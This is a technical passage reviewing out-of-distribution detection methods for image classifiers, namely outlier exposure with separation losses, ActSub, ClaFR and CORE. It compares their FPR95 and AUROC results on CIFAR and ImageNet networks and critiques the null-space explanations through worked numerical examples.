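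In practice, the full score does only slightly better than the maximum softmax probability alone. With the maximum softmax probability, the retrained networks had an FPR95 of 2.77% on CIFAR-10 and 29.96% on CIFAR-100. The full score lowered these to 2.49% and 29.47%. Most of the benefit of retraining therefore comes through the logits.

### Comparison with outlier exposure

The auxiliary outliers for the CIFAR experiments were 300,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a varied collection from the web. Wu and colleagues took a half-trained network, trained it with outlier exposure for 25 epochs, then added the new losses for another 25. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned fully trained networks for five epochs, using outliers from the larger ImageNet-21K collection. The table gives averages over five test datasets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet.

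| Training data and network | Null space | FPR95, outlier exposure | FPR95, new losses added | AUROC, outlier exposure | AUROC, new losses added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-40-2 | at least 118 | 3.36% | 2.49% | 99.02% | 98.93% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-40-2 | at least 28 | 37.77% | 29.47% | 92.21% | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | at least 412 | 56.96% | 50.34% | 90.19% | 90.90% |
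| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-40-1 | normally 0 | 46.41% | 44.26% | 89.04% | 89.09% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | at least 1,048 | 59.66% | 56.73% | 83.89% | 84.62% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | normally 0 | 57.51% | 56.88% | 84.92% | 85.13% |

The largest gain was on CIFAR-100, where FPR95 fell by 8.3 points. Over five runs, FPR95 averaged 36.3% for outlier exposure and 29.5% with the new losses, so the typical gain is closer to 6.8 points. That is still large compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was about one point for outlier exposure.

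WideResNet-40-1 has only 64 features for 100 classes, so its last layer normally has no null space for the outliers to move into. Its FPR95 improved by 2.15 points, and nearly three-quarters of that gain came from the textures dataset. ViT-B/16, whose last layer also has no null space, improved by only 0.63 points. These small gains fit the idea that the method needs spare dimensions. But ResNet-18 has a much larger null space than WideResNet-40-2 and gained less, so the benefit doesn't grow steadily with the number of spare dimensions.

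Results on near-OOD images were mixed. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, FPR95 fell from 7.20% to 4.65% on resized ImageNet images and from 19.55% to 17.65% on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 images, FPR95 fell only from 25.05% to 24.60%, and AUROC worsened slightly, from 94.86% to 94.69%.

The ablation on WideResNet-40-2 separates the two new losses:

| Losses in addition to cross-entropy | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
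|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 3.36% | 37.77% |
| Outlier exposure and clustering | 3.62% | 39.91% |
| Outlier exposure and separation | 2.65% | 33.30% |
| All three | 2.49% | 29.47% |

The separation loss alone accounts for a little over half of the CIFAR-100 gain. Adding the clustering loss to it contributes almost four more points, but clustering hurts performance when used without the separation loss. Wu and colleagues explain that the clustering loss affects only ID features and does little by itself to separate them from OOD features. Every row of the ablation includes outlier exposure, so it doesn't show whether the separation loss would work without it.

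Another test replaced the cosines with Euclidean distances, pushing outliers away from the class vectors in any direction. The CIFAR-100 FPR95 rose to 43.20%, worse than with outlier exposure alone. So the way the features are separated matters, not just the distance between them.

### Where the unfamiliar features end up

Wu and colleagues also measured how far features lie from the span of the class weights. Their reconstruction error is the part of a feature vector left over after projection onto that span, or in other words its null-space component. They report it for ID images and for test OOD images that the network never saw in training, along with the average cosine between each feature vector and the weight vector of its predicted class:

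| Model | Error, ID | Error, OOD | Difference | Cosine, ID | Cosine, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Outlier exposure and new losses | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.00003 |

The top row is direct evidence for the empirical claim behind null-space detection. Even without outliers in training, unfamiliar images had on average more of their features in the ignored directions than familiar ones. But the averages don't show how much the two groups overlap.

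Outlier exposure increased the difference from 0.13 to 0.42, and the new losses added only 0.01. This is expected if the class vectors sum to roughly zero, because equal logits then already place an outlier in the null space, up to the bias offset. Since the difference barely changed, a further move into the null space probably doesn't explain the better detection. The new losses had a much larger effect on the remaining alignment between OOD features and the predicted class, which fell from 0.32 to almost zero.

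These figures conflict with the motivation for the separation loss. Wu and colleagues plotted features from the outlier-exposure model and concluded that the OOD features lie in almost the same subspace as the ID features and do not extend into the spare dimensions. But the plot has only three axes, two for class weight vectors and one for the main direction of the OOD features. The network has at least 118 ignored dimensions, so a component spread evenly over them would have less than a tenth of its length along any one of them. The reconstruction error is better evidence because it covers all of the ignored dimensions.

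The errors are still hard to interpret as null-space shares because the paper doesn't name the dataset for these measurements or explain how it scales the features. The Euclidean distances it lists between features and class weights don't fit vectors of length one. With an average cosine of 0.79, such vectors would be at most 0.65 apart on average, but the paper gives 0.86. If feature lengths differ between models, longer features could account for some of the increase in error.

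The ID error also more than doubled, from 0.19 to 0.41, and stayed high with the clustering loss. ID and OOD images pass through the same layers, and outlier exposure doesn't penalise null-space components in ID images. A component shared by all ID images would be harmless to the classifier, and neural collapse allows one. The paper also reports that, after training with all the losses, OOD features were nearly perpendicular to the predicted class's weights on average but had a cosine of 0.31 with the class means. This suggests that the means probably extend into the null space, in directions that they partly share with the outliers.

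### Outliers unlike the auxiliary images

An outlier that training hasn't moved into the null space can still get a confident prediction from its row-space component, because the last layer ignores the rest. The method therefore depends on how well the effect generalizes from the auxiliary images to new ones. The OOD errors in the table come from unseen test data, so it generalizes to some extent.

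Hendrycks and colleagues found that the diversity of the training outliers matters more than how closely they resemble the test outliers. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers got better at detecting even emojis. But when the outliers were images with added noise, the network memorised the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. A CIFAR-100 classifier also hardly improved when its only outliers were the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

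Training on diverse outliers does not always help. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outlier exposure, it better detected images from most datasets with new classes, but not the handwritten digits of MNIST, which look very different from natural photographs. The training also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on known-class images with a changed appearance. An unusual-looking image may still belong to a known class, and training the classifier to give outliers equal probabilities for every class can remove the evidence for the correct one.

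*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) retested the method with other auxiliary and test images. On CIFAR-10, with Tiny ImageNet as the auxiliary set, the method's FPR95 was 8.95%, compared with 13.76% for outlier exposure in an earlier paper whose settings the retest followed. But its AUROC was worse, at 95.43% compared with 97.53%.

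The results on Places365, a set of scene photographs, help to explain this. The separation method accepted 21% of the photographs as familiar, while outlier exposure accepted 45%. The AUROCs imply that the photographs accepted with outlier exposure scored higher, on average, than at most 18% of the CIFAR-10 images, so they only just passed. Those accepted with the separation method scored higher, on average, than at least 32%. The separation method therefore missed fewer outliers, but the ones it missed scored more like ordinary ID images. This would happen if training moved most outliers out of the row space and left the rest largely where they were.

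On ImageNet, Shen and colleagues found a smaller gain than Wu and colleagues had, with an FPR95 of 60.19% against 61.94%. Their own method, RecOE, reached 36.32%. RecOE learns two subspaces rather than using the span of the class weights. One subspace reconstructs ID features well, the other reconstructs auxiliary outliers well, and the method compares an input's reconstruction errors in the two. It also adjusts the network to separate the two kinds of features. So the split between row space and null space, which serves classification, may not be the best one for outlier training.

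RecOE's results also vary greatly between test sets. Its FPR95 was 7.85% on iNaturalist's plant images, compared with 44.25% for the separation method. The auxiliary images came from ImageNet-21K, which contains many plants but few photographs that resemble textures. RecOE accepted 55% of the texture images as in-distribution, and the separation method accepted 60%. Mahalanobis++, a distance-based detector that uses no auxiliary outliers, accepted fewer than 6%.

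## Splitting features by the classifier's singular values

A direction belongs to the null space only if it has no effect on the logits. ActSub (Zöngür et al., 2025) relaxes this definition to include directions with very little effect. It works with ordinary trained classifiers and doesn't need outliers for training. On a ResNet-50, a score based on these directions alone detected far-OOD images better than the energy score, but it did much worse on near-OOD images. On MobileNetV2, a smaller network, it beat the energy score only on textures. ClaFR, a simpler method from the same year, measures how much of a feature vector lies along the classifier's strongest directions and needs no training data.

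### Ordering directions by their effect

The singular value decomposition, which also appeared in FEVER-OOD's analysis, splits the effect of the last layer into independent parts:

Wh = σ₁(v₁·h)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·h)u₂ + …

The singular value σᵢ measures how strongly the direction vᵢ affects the logits, and it is zero for directions in the null space. ActSub sorts all d directions by singular value, from largest to smallest, and splits the list after the first k. The part of h along the first k directions is the "decisive" component of h, and the rest is the "insignificant" component.

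A new three-feature classifier shows how the insignificant subspace differs from the exact null space. It has class vectors w₁ = (1, 0.1, 0) and w₂ = (−1, 0.1, 0) and no bias. The singular values are 1.41 for the first axis, 0.14 for the second and 0 for the third. The null space is the third axis alone, but with k = 1 the insignificant subspace also includes the second. Moving along the second axis from (3, 1, 2) to (3, 5, 2) changes the logits only from (3.1, −2.9) to (3.5, −2.5).

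Zöngür and colleagues choose k so that the two components have about the same average length over the training images. Their formula minimises the average of the insignificant length minus the decisive length, but omits the absolute value needed to make the lengths match. This difference keeps falling as k grows, so the formula as printed would make every direction decisive. For (3, 1, 2), the difference is −0.76 at k = 1, −1.16 at k = 2 and −3.74 at k = 3. With the absolute value, k = 1 is the best choice for this example.

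On ResNet-50, the resulting insignificant subspace is larger than the null space, so the null-space components of the training images must be shorter, on average, than their row-space components. If they were longer, balancing the two lengths would require moving some of the null space to the decisive side.

A direction with a small singular value has little effect on the logits per unit of movement, but its total effect can still be large if the features vary widely along it. If the second feature in the example ranged from −50 to 50, it would change each logit by up to 10 despite its small weights. To check whether this matters in practice, Zöngür and colleagues measured classification accuracy using the decisive component alone. On both ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, accuracy had levelled off by the balanced cut-off. The discarded directions therefore matter little for choosing a class, although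 they could still affect the energy score.

### The weakest direction that still affects the logits

In many trained networks, the direction with the smallest non-zero singular value is almost the same as the softmax-invariant direction p = W⁺**1**, which raises all logits equally. In the new example the two directions are the same, because p = (0, 10, 0) lies along the second axis. Zöngür and colleagues suggest that training does not optimize this direction because it has no effect on the loss.

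Weight decay offers a more specific explanation. It shrinks the sum of the class vectors, which gives the logit direction **1**, in which all entries are equal, a small singular value. The definition of p then strengthens the match:

p = Σᵢ (uᵢ·**1** / σᵢ) vᵢ

Dividing by σᵢ gives the weakest directions the most weight. If **1** had equal components along two logit directions with singular values of 1 and 0.1, p would have a cosine of 0.995 with the weaker one.

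The result also supports the earlier suggestion that FEVER-OOD's penalty on small singular values acts mainly on this direction, though Zöngür and colleagues studied different networks.

Principal component analysis (PCA), the method behind the principal-subspace residual, instead places much of p among the high-variance directions on ResNet-50. Both results can hold because a unit step along the weakest direction raises each logit by only about σ_min/√C, so features can vary widely along it without changing the logits much.

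### Comparing the ignored parts of two images

Where NuSA compares lengths, ActSub's first score compares the direction of the insignificant component with those of training images:

S_ignored = −log(1 − c)

Here c is the average cosine between the input's insignificant component and the N most similar insignificant components from a random 10% of the training data. The method adapts NNGuide, an earlier detector that compares whole feature vectors in a similar way and weights the result by energy. The logarithm spreads out cosines that lie in a narrow range. For example, a cosine of 0.90 gives a score of 2.30, and 0.99 gives 4.61.

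Suppose the nearest training image has the feature vector (3, 1, 2), and its insignificant component is (0, 1, 2). For a new input (3, 2, 1), this component is (0, 2, 1), which has the same length as the training image's, but the cosine between the two is 0.8. For (3, 2, 4), the component is twice as long as the training image's but points in the same direction, so the cosine is 1. ActSub's first score can therefore detect a change in direction that a length-based score misses, but it can't detect a change in length alone.

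A good result for this score therefore shows that the components of unfamiliar images in the ignored directions form different patterns, not that they are larger. But the score can't improve merely because the row-space component shrinks, which is one way NuSA can succeed without any new evidence in the null space.

### The test on ResNet-50

Zöngür and colleagues tested this score with several choices of subspace. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and the OpenOOD benchmark, which has two near-OOD and three far-OOD datasets. For the PCA residual, they removed the 512 directions that hold 95% of the variance of the training features. The table includes energy for comparison:

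| Part of the features compared | Near-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA residual | 64.10% | 75.84% | 71.55% | 63.00% |
| PCA residual with the softmax-invariant direction added | 65.68% | 78.42% | 90.62% | 34.94% |
| Exact null space | 66.43% | 77.64% | 92.20% | 31.11% |
| ActSub's wider subspace | 67.51% | 76.27% | 92.74% | 29.51% |
| Decisive component | 70.18% | 73.74% | 76.34% | 60.50% |
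| Whole feature vector | 71.75% | 70.11% | 87.77% | 40.80% |
| Energy, from the logits | 75.89% | 68.56% | 89.47% | 38.40% |

Scoring images using only the exact null space is the most direct test of the idea behind this method, because feature components in that space don't contribute to the logits. This score detected far-OOD images better than energy did. Including directions with small effects on the logits raised AUROC by only half a point, so most of the far-OOD evidence was already in the exact null space.

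The decisive component did much worse than the null space on far-OOD images, and using the whole feature vector, which includes this component, lowered the AUROC from 92.74% to 87.77%. Zöngür and colleagues explain that training pulls features, including those of unfamiliar images, towards the class directions. The decisive component of an unfamiliar image may then closely resemble that of some training image.

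The order is reversed on near-OOD images, where the whole feature vector beat the null space by more than five points and energy beat both. Images of new but similar classes apparently produce ordinary patterns in the directions the classifier ignores, so a detector has to look for small differences in the directions related to particular classes.

A result from *Don't Replace, Complement* supports this interpretation. Its method, PLUS, projects a feature vector onto 16 directions that are especially active for the predicted class, then measures how unusual the resulting position is for that class. Adding this measure to the energy of a ResNet-50 raised the near-OOD AUROC from 75.89% to 80.71%. In a control with 16 random directions, the same kind of measure brought no near-OOD gain over a strong distance-based detector. The choice of directions therefore mattered, although PLUS finds them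 from the features and not from W.

### Why PCA lost this comparison

In the 2022 tests, Wang and colleagues found that the principal-subspace residual beat NuSA on both textures and plants. Those tests measured lengths, while ActSub compares directions, which may explain why the PCA result seems to contradict them. An unusually long PCA residual suggests that an input is out-of-distribution, but the direction of a short residual may be mostly noise.

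Moving just the softmax-invariant direction into the PCA residual raised the far-OOD AUROC by 19 points. Zöngür and colleagues take this as evidence that a direction's effect on the classifier matters more than its variance. But the exact null space scored even higher without containing the softmax-invariant direction, so including that direction isn't the only way to make the comparison informative.

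The subspaces also differed in size. The PCA residual had 1,536 dimensions and the null space about 1,048. The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining difference between them comes from size.

### Energy from the decisive part

ActSub's second score is an energy score computed from the decisive component after activation shaping, which means adjusting the features before the last layer to make the energy more informative. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give formulas for several such methods. ReAct caps each feature at a fixed value. SCALE, the default in ActSub, multiplies the whole feature vector by e^r, where

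r = (sum of all features) / (sum of the features above a chosen percentile)

This factor depends on the individual features, so two inputs with the same logits can receive different scores. In the original three-feature classifier, (4, 1, 0.5) and (4, 1, 6) both have logits (4, 1). If only the largest feature lies above the percentile, r is 5.5/4 = 1.38 for the first vector and 11/6 = 1.83 for the second. The energies are about 15.8 and 25.0 after scaling, compared with 4.05 for both without SCALE.

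Zöngür and colleagues regard such differences as interference, because the ignored features can change the scaling in either direction. ActSub removes these features (the null-space component) before scaling. In this example, both vectors then become (4, 1, 0), and both energies are about 14.0.

But projection can produce negative features even when all the original features are positive. Guglielmo and Masana warn that SCALE can then fail, because the sum of all features may be close to zero or negative, and r no longer has to be at least 1. They tested ViT-B/16, whose features can be negative even without projection, and found an average AUROC of 68.64% for SCALE and 72.35% for ordinary energy.

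On ResNet-50, this problem didn't prevent good results. The table shows the second score alone, using SCALE:

| Features given to SCALE | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 81.36% | 96.53% |
| Row-space component | 81.68% | 96.35% |
| Decisive component | 84.90% | 93.58% |

Removing the exact null space changed almost nothing, so any interference from it must be small. The near-OOD gain and the far-OOD loss both came from also removing row-space directions with small singular values.

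The softmax-invariant direction is one of the directions removed, but its removal can't explain the loss by itself. When Zöngür and colleagues used principal components without that direction, SCALE kept a far-OOD AUROC of 96.36%. Other weak directions must therefore contain some of the far-OOD evidence.

### Combining the two scores

With the signs arranged so that a high value suggests a familiar input, the full ActSub score is

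score = (S_ignored)^λ × S_decisive

where S_decisive is the energy after shaping. The exponent λ controls the influence of the ignored directions, and λ = 0 removes them. The two parts make up for each other's weaknesses. Adding the first score to the second raised the far-OOD AUROC from 93.58% to 96.96%, while the near-OOD AUROC fell only slightly, from 84.90% to 84.24%.

Compared with ordinary SCALE, the full method raised AUROC by 2.9 points on near-OOD images and 0.4 on far-OOD images. FPR95 fell from 59.8% to 52.6% for near-OOD and from 16.5% to 14.3% for far-OOD. The larger gain was on near-OOD images, where the null space is least informative, and it came from the change to the decisive part. With ReAct as the shaping method, the gains were 0.3 points for near-OOD and 2.9 for far-OOD. SCALE's far-OOD AUROC was already so high that the ignored directions could add little.

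A simpler combination leaves out shaping and multiplies S_ignored by the ordinary energy. Zöngür and colleagues tested it on iNaturalist, textures and two sets of scene photographs, SUN and Places. The average AUROC rose from 86.17% for energy alone to 92.87%, and FPR95 fell from 58.41% to 32.08%. This is good evidence that the ignored directions contain useful information that the logits don't.

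But NNGuide, which compares whole feature vectors, reached 91.82% on the same images. Comparing inputs with training features was therefore enough to get most of the gain over energy, and the choice of ignored directions added about one point. Similarly, using whole feature vectors for the full method's first score lowered the far-OOD AUROC only from 96.96% to 96.00%.

On those four test sets, the full method averaged 96.74% AUROC, compared with 95.71% for SCALE and 95.98% for CoRP, a nonlinear relative of PCA detectors. Wang and colleagues warned in 2022 that many images in SUN and Places can't be distinguished from in-distribution ones, so small differences on these sets are hard to interpret. With a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR images, ActSub also had a lower FPR95 than SCALE, at 15.4% versus 17.8% on CIFAR-10 and 41.3% versus 45.9% on CIFAR-100.

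The exact null space of a ViT-B/16's last layer normally contains only the zero vector, but relaxing the definition gives this model some ignored directions too. Combining ActSub with GEN, a score based on class probabilities, raised near-OOD AUROC from 76.30% to 78.45%. On far-OOD images, the gain was only 0.3 points.

### MobileNetV2 and other limits

The first score was much less reliable on MobileNetV2. The table compares its AUROC with that of energy on both networks:

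| Test images | ResNet-50, ignored directions | ResNet-50, energy | MobileNetV2, ignored directions | MobileNetV2, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 91.77% | 89.95% | 70.43% | 88.91% |
| SUN | 87.43% | 85.89% | 73.12% | 84.50% |
| Places | 82.08% | 82.86% | 64.83% | 81.19% |
| Textures | 98.33% | 85.99% | 96.42% | 85.03% |
| Average | 89.90% | 86.17% | 76.20% | 84.91% |

On MobileNetV2, scoring inputs by the ignored directions worked far better than the energy score on textures and far worse on everything else. As with NuSA, some of the success on textures may come from how the photographs look rather than from their unfamiliar classes.

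Zöngür and colleagues don't explain the failure. One possible cause is that MobileNetV2 has only 1,280 features for 1,000 classes, so its null space may have as few as 280 dimensions, about a quarter of ResNet-50's. To make the two components equally long, ActSub may have to treat many row-space directions as insignificant when they are not. Testing the exact null space by itself on MobileNetV2 would help check this.

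The full method still did well on MobileNetV2, with an average AUROC of 95.37% against 92.52% for SCALE. But the decisive part alone reached 95.00%. Adding the ignored directions improved results on textures but slightly worsened them on the other three sets.

The best λ was 2 for ResNet-50 and 0.5 for MobileNetV2. Zöngür and colleagues chose it using NINCO, a set of carefully checked OOD images that was not among the four test sets. Such tuning is probably not a serious problem. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, found that tuning one constant on a separate validation set did not inflate the results, while tuning it on the OOD test dataset itself added 0.5 points of AUROC on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. However, they used a different detector, and ActSub has other settings to choose, such as SCALE's percentile.

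Zöngür and colleagues list three further limits: ActSub needs training data, it requires a linear last layer, and they tested it only on image classification. ActSub uses 10% of the training data by default, but a much smaller set works nearly as well. When they replaced the training sample with cluster centres equal in number to 0.1% of the training images, the far-OOD AUROC fell from 96.96% to 96.85% and the near-OOD AUROC from 84.24% to 83.73%.

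### ClaFR

Classifier-based Feature Reconstruction (ClaFR), by Wang, Lu and colleagues, avoids training data altogether. It starts from the same decomposition of W but measures length, as NuSA does. The method has four steps:

1. Scale the feature vector h to length one.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of W.
3. Keep the smallest number m of strongest directions whose singular values add up to more than 90% of the total.
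4. Score the input by the length of its projection onto those m directions. A low value suggests an OOD input.

The name refers to the reconstruction error, which is the length of the part of the vector that the projection leaves out. For a vector of length one, the error is √(1 − s²), where s is the projection length, so the two measures rank inputs identically. Without scaling, the rankings can differ. In the original three-feature classifier, (4, 1, 0.5) and (4, 1, 6) have the same projection length, √17, but reconstruction errors of 0.5 and 6. The paper's printed algorithm normalises the vector but uses the original in its last line, which appears to be a mistake.

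ClaFR's score differs from the last layer's NuSA score only in leaving out the weak row-space directions. In the classifier with singular values of 1.41 and 0.14, the first accounts for 91% of the total, so ClaFR keeps only the first axis. NuSA keeps the first two:

| Feature vector | NuSA score | ClaFR score |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 2) | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| (3, 5, 2) | 0.95 | 0.49 |

The two scores differ on which vector is more familiar. The second vector has a large component along a direction that barely affects the logits. NuSA counts this component as part of the row space, while ClaFR counts it as missing from the reconstruction. Using singular values instead of the QR decomposition matters only because it orders the directions by how strongly they affect the logits.

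ClaFR also omits the term that Cook and colleagues added to the training loss, and it uses only the last layer. Like ClaFR, NuSA doesn't need training data at test time.

Wang, Lu and colleagues tested ClaFR on five OOD datasets for ImageNet. With their contrastively trained ResNet-50, averaging the individual results gives an AUROC of 89.2%, compared with 85.0% for energy. With standard published weights for MobileNetV2, ClaFR still averaged 83.6%, compared with 75.1% for energy and 82.9% for the shaping method ASH, and it beat energy on all five datasets.

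On MobileNetV2, ClaFR did better than ActSub's first score on iNaturalist (an AUROC of 89.16% against 70.43%) but worse on textures (88.68% against 96.42%). The two papers' baseline results also differ, so the comparison is only approximate. But it suggests that the share of a feature vector along the strong directions can be informative even when the pattern in the weak directions is not.

ClaFR's results on near-OOD images were mixed. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10 images as OOD inputs, ClaFR had a higher AUROC than the energy score (75.29% against 72.16%). But it accepted more of the CIFAR-10 images at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images (an FPR95 of 87.51% against 84.75%).

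ClaFR is also fast and needs little storage. Scoring an image took about 0.012 milliseconds and 12 MiB of storage, compared with 8.26 milliseconds and 20 GiB for a detector that searches stored training features for the nearest neighbours. Results were similar when the method kept between 80% and 95% of the sum of the singular values. Wang, Lu and colleagues did not include NuSA among their baselines, so their comparison doesn't show whether leaving out the weak directions improves on that older score.

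## Residuals orthogonal to a single class's weights

ActSub and ClaFR divide the feature space once, using all the class weights together. CORE, which Yang, Kim and Bahk published in March 2026, divides it differently for each predicted class. It removes only the component of a feature vector that lies along that class's weight vector, then checks whether the remainder points in the class's usual direction. Adding this check to the energy score raised the average AUROC over five networks from 80.6% to 84.9%. Much of the remainder still affects the logits, and in ViT-B/16 all of it does, although *CORE* describes it as everything the classifier discards.

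### The membership score

Let w be the weight vector of the class with the highest logit. Removing the component of h along w leaves the remainder r:

r = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

In advance, the method averages the remainders of the training images in each class c and scales the average to length one, which gives a direction m_c. A new input with predicted class c then gets the score

membership = cos(r, m_c)

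A high value suggests a familiar input. In the original three-feature classifier, (4, 1, 0.5) belongs to the first class, whose weight vector is (1, 0, 0). Removing (4, 0, 0) leaves (0, 1, 0.5). Suppose the average remainder of the first class points the same way. Four inputs with the same first feature then compare as follows:

| Feature vector | Remainder | Length of remainder | Length of null-space component | Membership |
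|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0.5) | (0, 1, 0.5) | 1.12 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| (4, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) | 2.24 | 1 | 1.00 |
| (4, 1, 6) | (0, 1, 6) | 6.08 | 6 | 0.59 |
| (4, 0, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The vector (4, 2, 1) gets a perfect score even though its remainder is twice as long as usual. The vector (4, 0, 0.5) gets the lowest score. Its null-space component is normal, and only its second feature, which the classifier uses, has changed.

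Energy and membership have different scales, so CORE subtracts each score's training mean, divides by its standard deviation, and adds the two results. It has to store only one direction per class, which takes about 8 MB for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. About 13 training images per class are enough to estimate these directions. Using the whole ImageNet training set raised the AUROC by at most 0.8 points.

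### Why the remainder is not the null space

CORE's remainder is perpendicular to only one class vector, not to all of them as a null-space component is, so it helps decide which class the network predicts. In the example, the remainder (0, 1, 0.5) sets the second class's logit to 1. If it grew to (0, 5, 0.5), that logit would be 5 and the prediction would change. Yang, Kim and Bahk acknowledge some "cross-talk" with the other class weights but still treat the remainder as separate from the classifier's confidence.

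The overlap with the null space varies greatly across the five tested networks. The table also gives the alignment gap, which is the average membership score of ID inputs minus that of OOD inputs.

| Network and training data | Dimensions available to the remainder | Dimensions in the null space | Alignment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 511 | at least 412 | 0.06 |
| WideResNet-40-2, CIFAR-100 | 127 | at least 28 | 0.05 |
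| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2,047 | at least 1,048 | 0.09 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 767 | normally 0 | 0.27 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 1,023 | at least 24 | 0.33 |

(The paper lists 640 features for WideResNet-40-2, but the standard version has 128, which the table assumes.)

The two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, have the largest gaps and almost no null space. On ViT-B/16, membership alone reached an AUROC of 82.3%, compared with 79.3% for energy, so membership's performance there can't come from the null space.

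On that network the remainder isn't even invisible to logit-based detectors, as the paper claims. When the class vectors span the whole feature space, the logits determine the feature vector exactly:

h = W⁺(logits − b)

One could therefore compute the membership score from the thousand logits, the class weights and the stored directions. The last layer preserves this evidence in the logits, but the energy score loses it by reducing them to one number.

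The remainder may largely reflect which other classes usually get high logits alongside a given class. A photograph of one dog breed, for example, tends to produce fairly high logits for similar breeds. An unfamiliar object that the network mistakes for that breed might have the same top logit but a different pattern among the others. CORE would then resemble KL matching, which also compares an input with a class's usual pattern.

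On ResNet-50, the evidence could come from both the row-space and null-space parts of the remainder. Computing the cosine separately for each part would show how much it contributes. ActSub's cosine score suggests that the null-space part is useful for far-OOD images.

### Results on five networks

Yang, Kim and Bahk used eight OOD datasets for each network and compared CORE with 16 other detectors. The table gives average AUROCs:

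| Network and training data | Energy | Membership | CORE | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 75.3% | 82.1% | ComboOOD, 87.7% |
| WideResNet-40-2, CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 76.3% | 80.8% | ComboOOD, 85.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0% | 84.3% | 86.7% | SCALE, 86.7% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.3% | 82.3% | 84.3% | MDS++, 84.1% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0% | 88.2% | 90.7% | ViM, 89.6% |
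| Average | 80.6% | 81.3% | 84.9% | MDS++, 83.6% |

ComboOOD adds a Mahalanobis distance to a nearest-neighbour distance, and MDS++ is a Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to length one. Combining energy and membership beat using either alone on every network. The alignment gap poorly predicts how well membership detects out-of-distribution inputs. ResNet-50's gap is a third of ViT-B/16's, but its membership AUROC is higher because detection also depends on how widely the scores spread around their averages.

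On ResNet-50, about three-quarters of CORE's gain over energy came from ImageNet-O and textures. Both sets have problems that put energy at a disadvantage, as the tests of NuSA showed. On the other six sets, the average gain was only about 1.5 points, compared with about 4 on ViT-B/16 and 6 on Swin-B. CORE thus improved on energy most consistently on the models whose last layer has little or no null space.

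The ViT-B/16 results are less favourable to CORE when measured by FPR95. CORE accepted 61.8% of OOD images, slightly more than energy (60.7%) and clearly more than ReAct (57.7%).

CORE's lead in the overall average also depends on the amount of training data. In the main ImageNet comparison, detectors that needed training images got only about 1% of them. Using the full set raises ComboOOD's AUROC on ViT-B/16 from 71.2% to 83.7%. With full data, ComboOOD averages 85.8% over all five networks and CORE averages 85.3%. CORE still leads on the three ImageNet networks, so its main advantages are that it needs little data and works consistently across them.

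CORE is weaker when the OOD classes closely resemble the training classes. On SSB-Hard, a set of images from classes close to those in ImageNet, energy alone beat CORE with ResNet-50 (70.3% to 67.6%) and ViT-B/16 (71.5% to 70.1%), though not with Swin-B. Energy also did better on both CIFAR-100 networks when the OOD images came from CIFAR-10. The paper's explanation is that the remainders of closely related classes point in similar directions.

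An average direction also doesn't capture how much a class normally varies around it. PLUS, the method in *Don't Replace, Complement*, uses this variation. Replacing each class's own covariance with a shared one removed almost all of its near-OOD gain on ResNet-50. Adding a measure of spread to CORE might therefore help with similar classes.

### Why add the two scores

Yang, Kim and Bahk argue that energy misses OOD inputs with high logits, while membership misses those whose remainder happens to point in the usual direction. They say that when the two are added, either a low energy or a low membership score can trigger detection.

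When the two scores are added, a high one can cancel a low one. An input two standard deviations above average in energy and two below in membership has a total of zero, the same as an average training image. A rule that flagged an input whenever either score was low would use the smaller of the two. The paper tested a smooth version of that rule, which did worse than the sum, averaging 83.8% compared with 84.9%.

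The remainder is perpendicular to w, which the paper also gives as a reason that the two scores are independent. This doesn't guarantee independence, because energy depends on all the logits, including those that the remainder affects, and because perpendicular parts of a vector can vary together across images. The measured correlation between the scores on ID images is better evidence. It was below 0.1 for ResNet-18 and both transformers, 0.32 for ResNet-50 and 0.49 for WideResNet. The paper attributes CORE's lower ranking on WideResNet partly to this high correlation. But that network also had the largest gain over the better of the two scores, 3.6 points, so correlation alone doesn't predict how much adding the scores will help.

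### Direction and length as evidence

Like ActSub's cosine score, the membership score can detect changes in the remainder's direction that NuSA and the principal-subspace residual miss, but it can't detect changes in length alone. If every familiar input had the remainder (0, 1, 0.5), an input with the remainder (0, −1, −0.5) would have a membership score of −1, even though its remainder would have the same length.

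A score can use an angle without using direction in this sense, because the angle between a vector and its projection onto a subspace shows how far the vector leans out of the subspace but not which way. NuSA uses this angle. *GradPCA* (2025), which works with gradients, measures the share of a vector's length that lies in a subspace. It cites Guan and colleagues (2023), who found that the angle is often more informative than the length of the residual.

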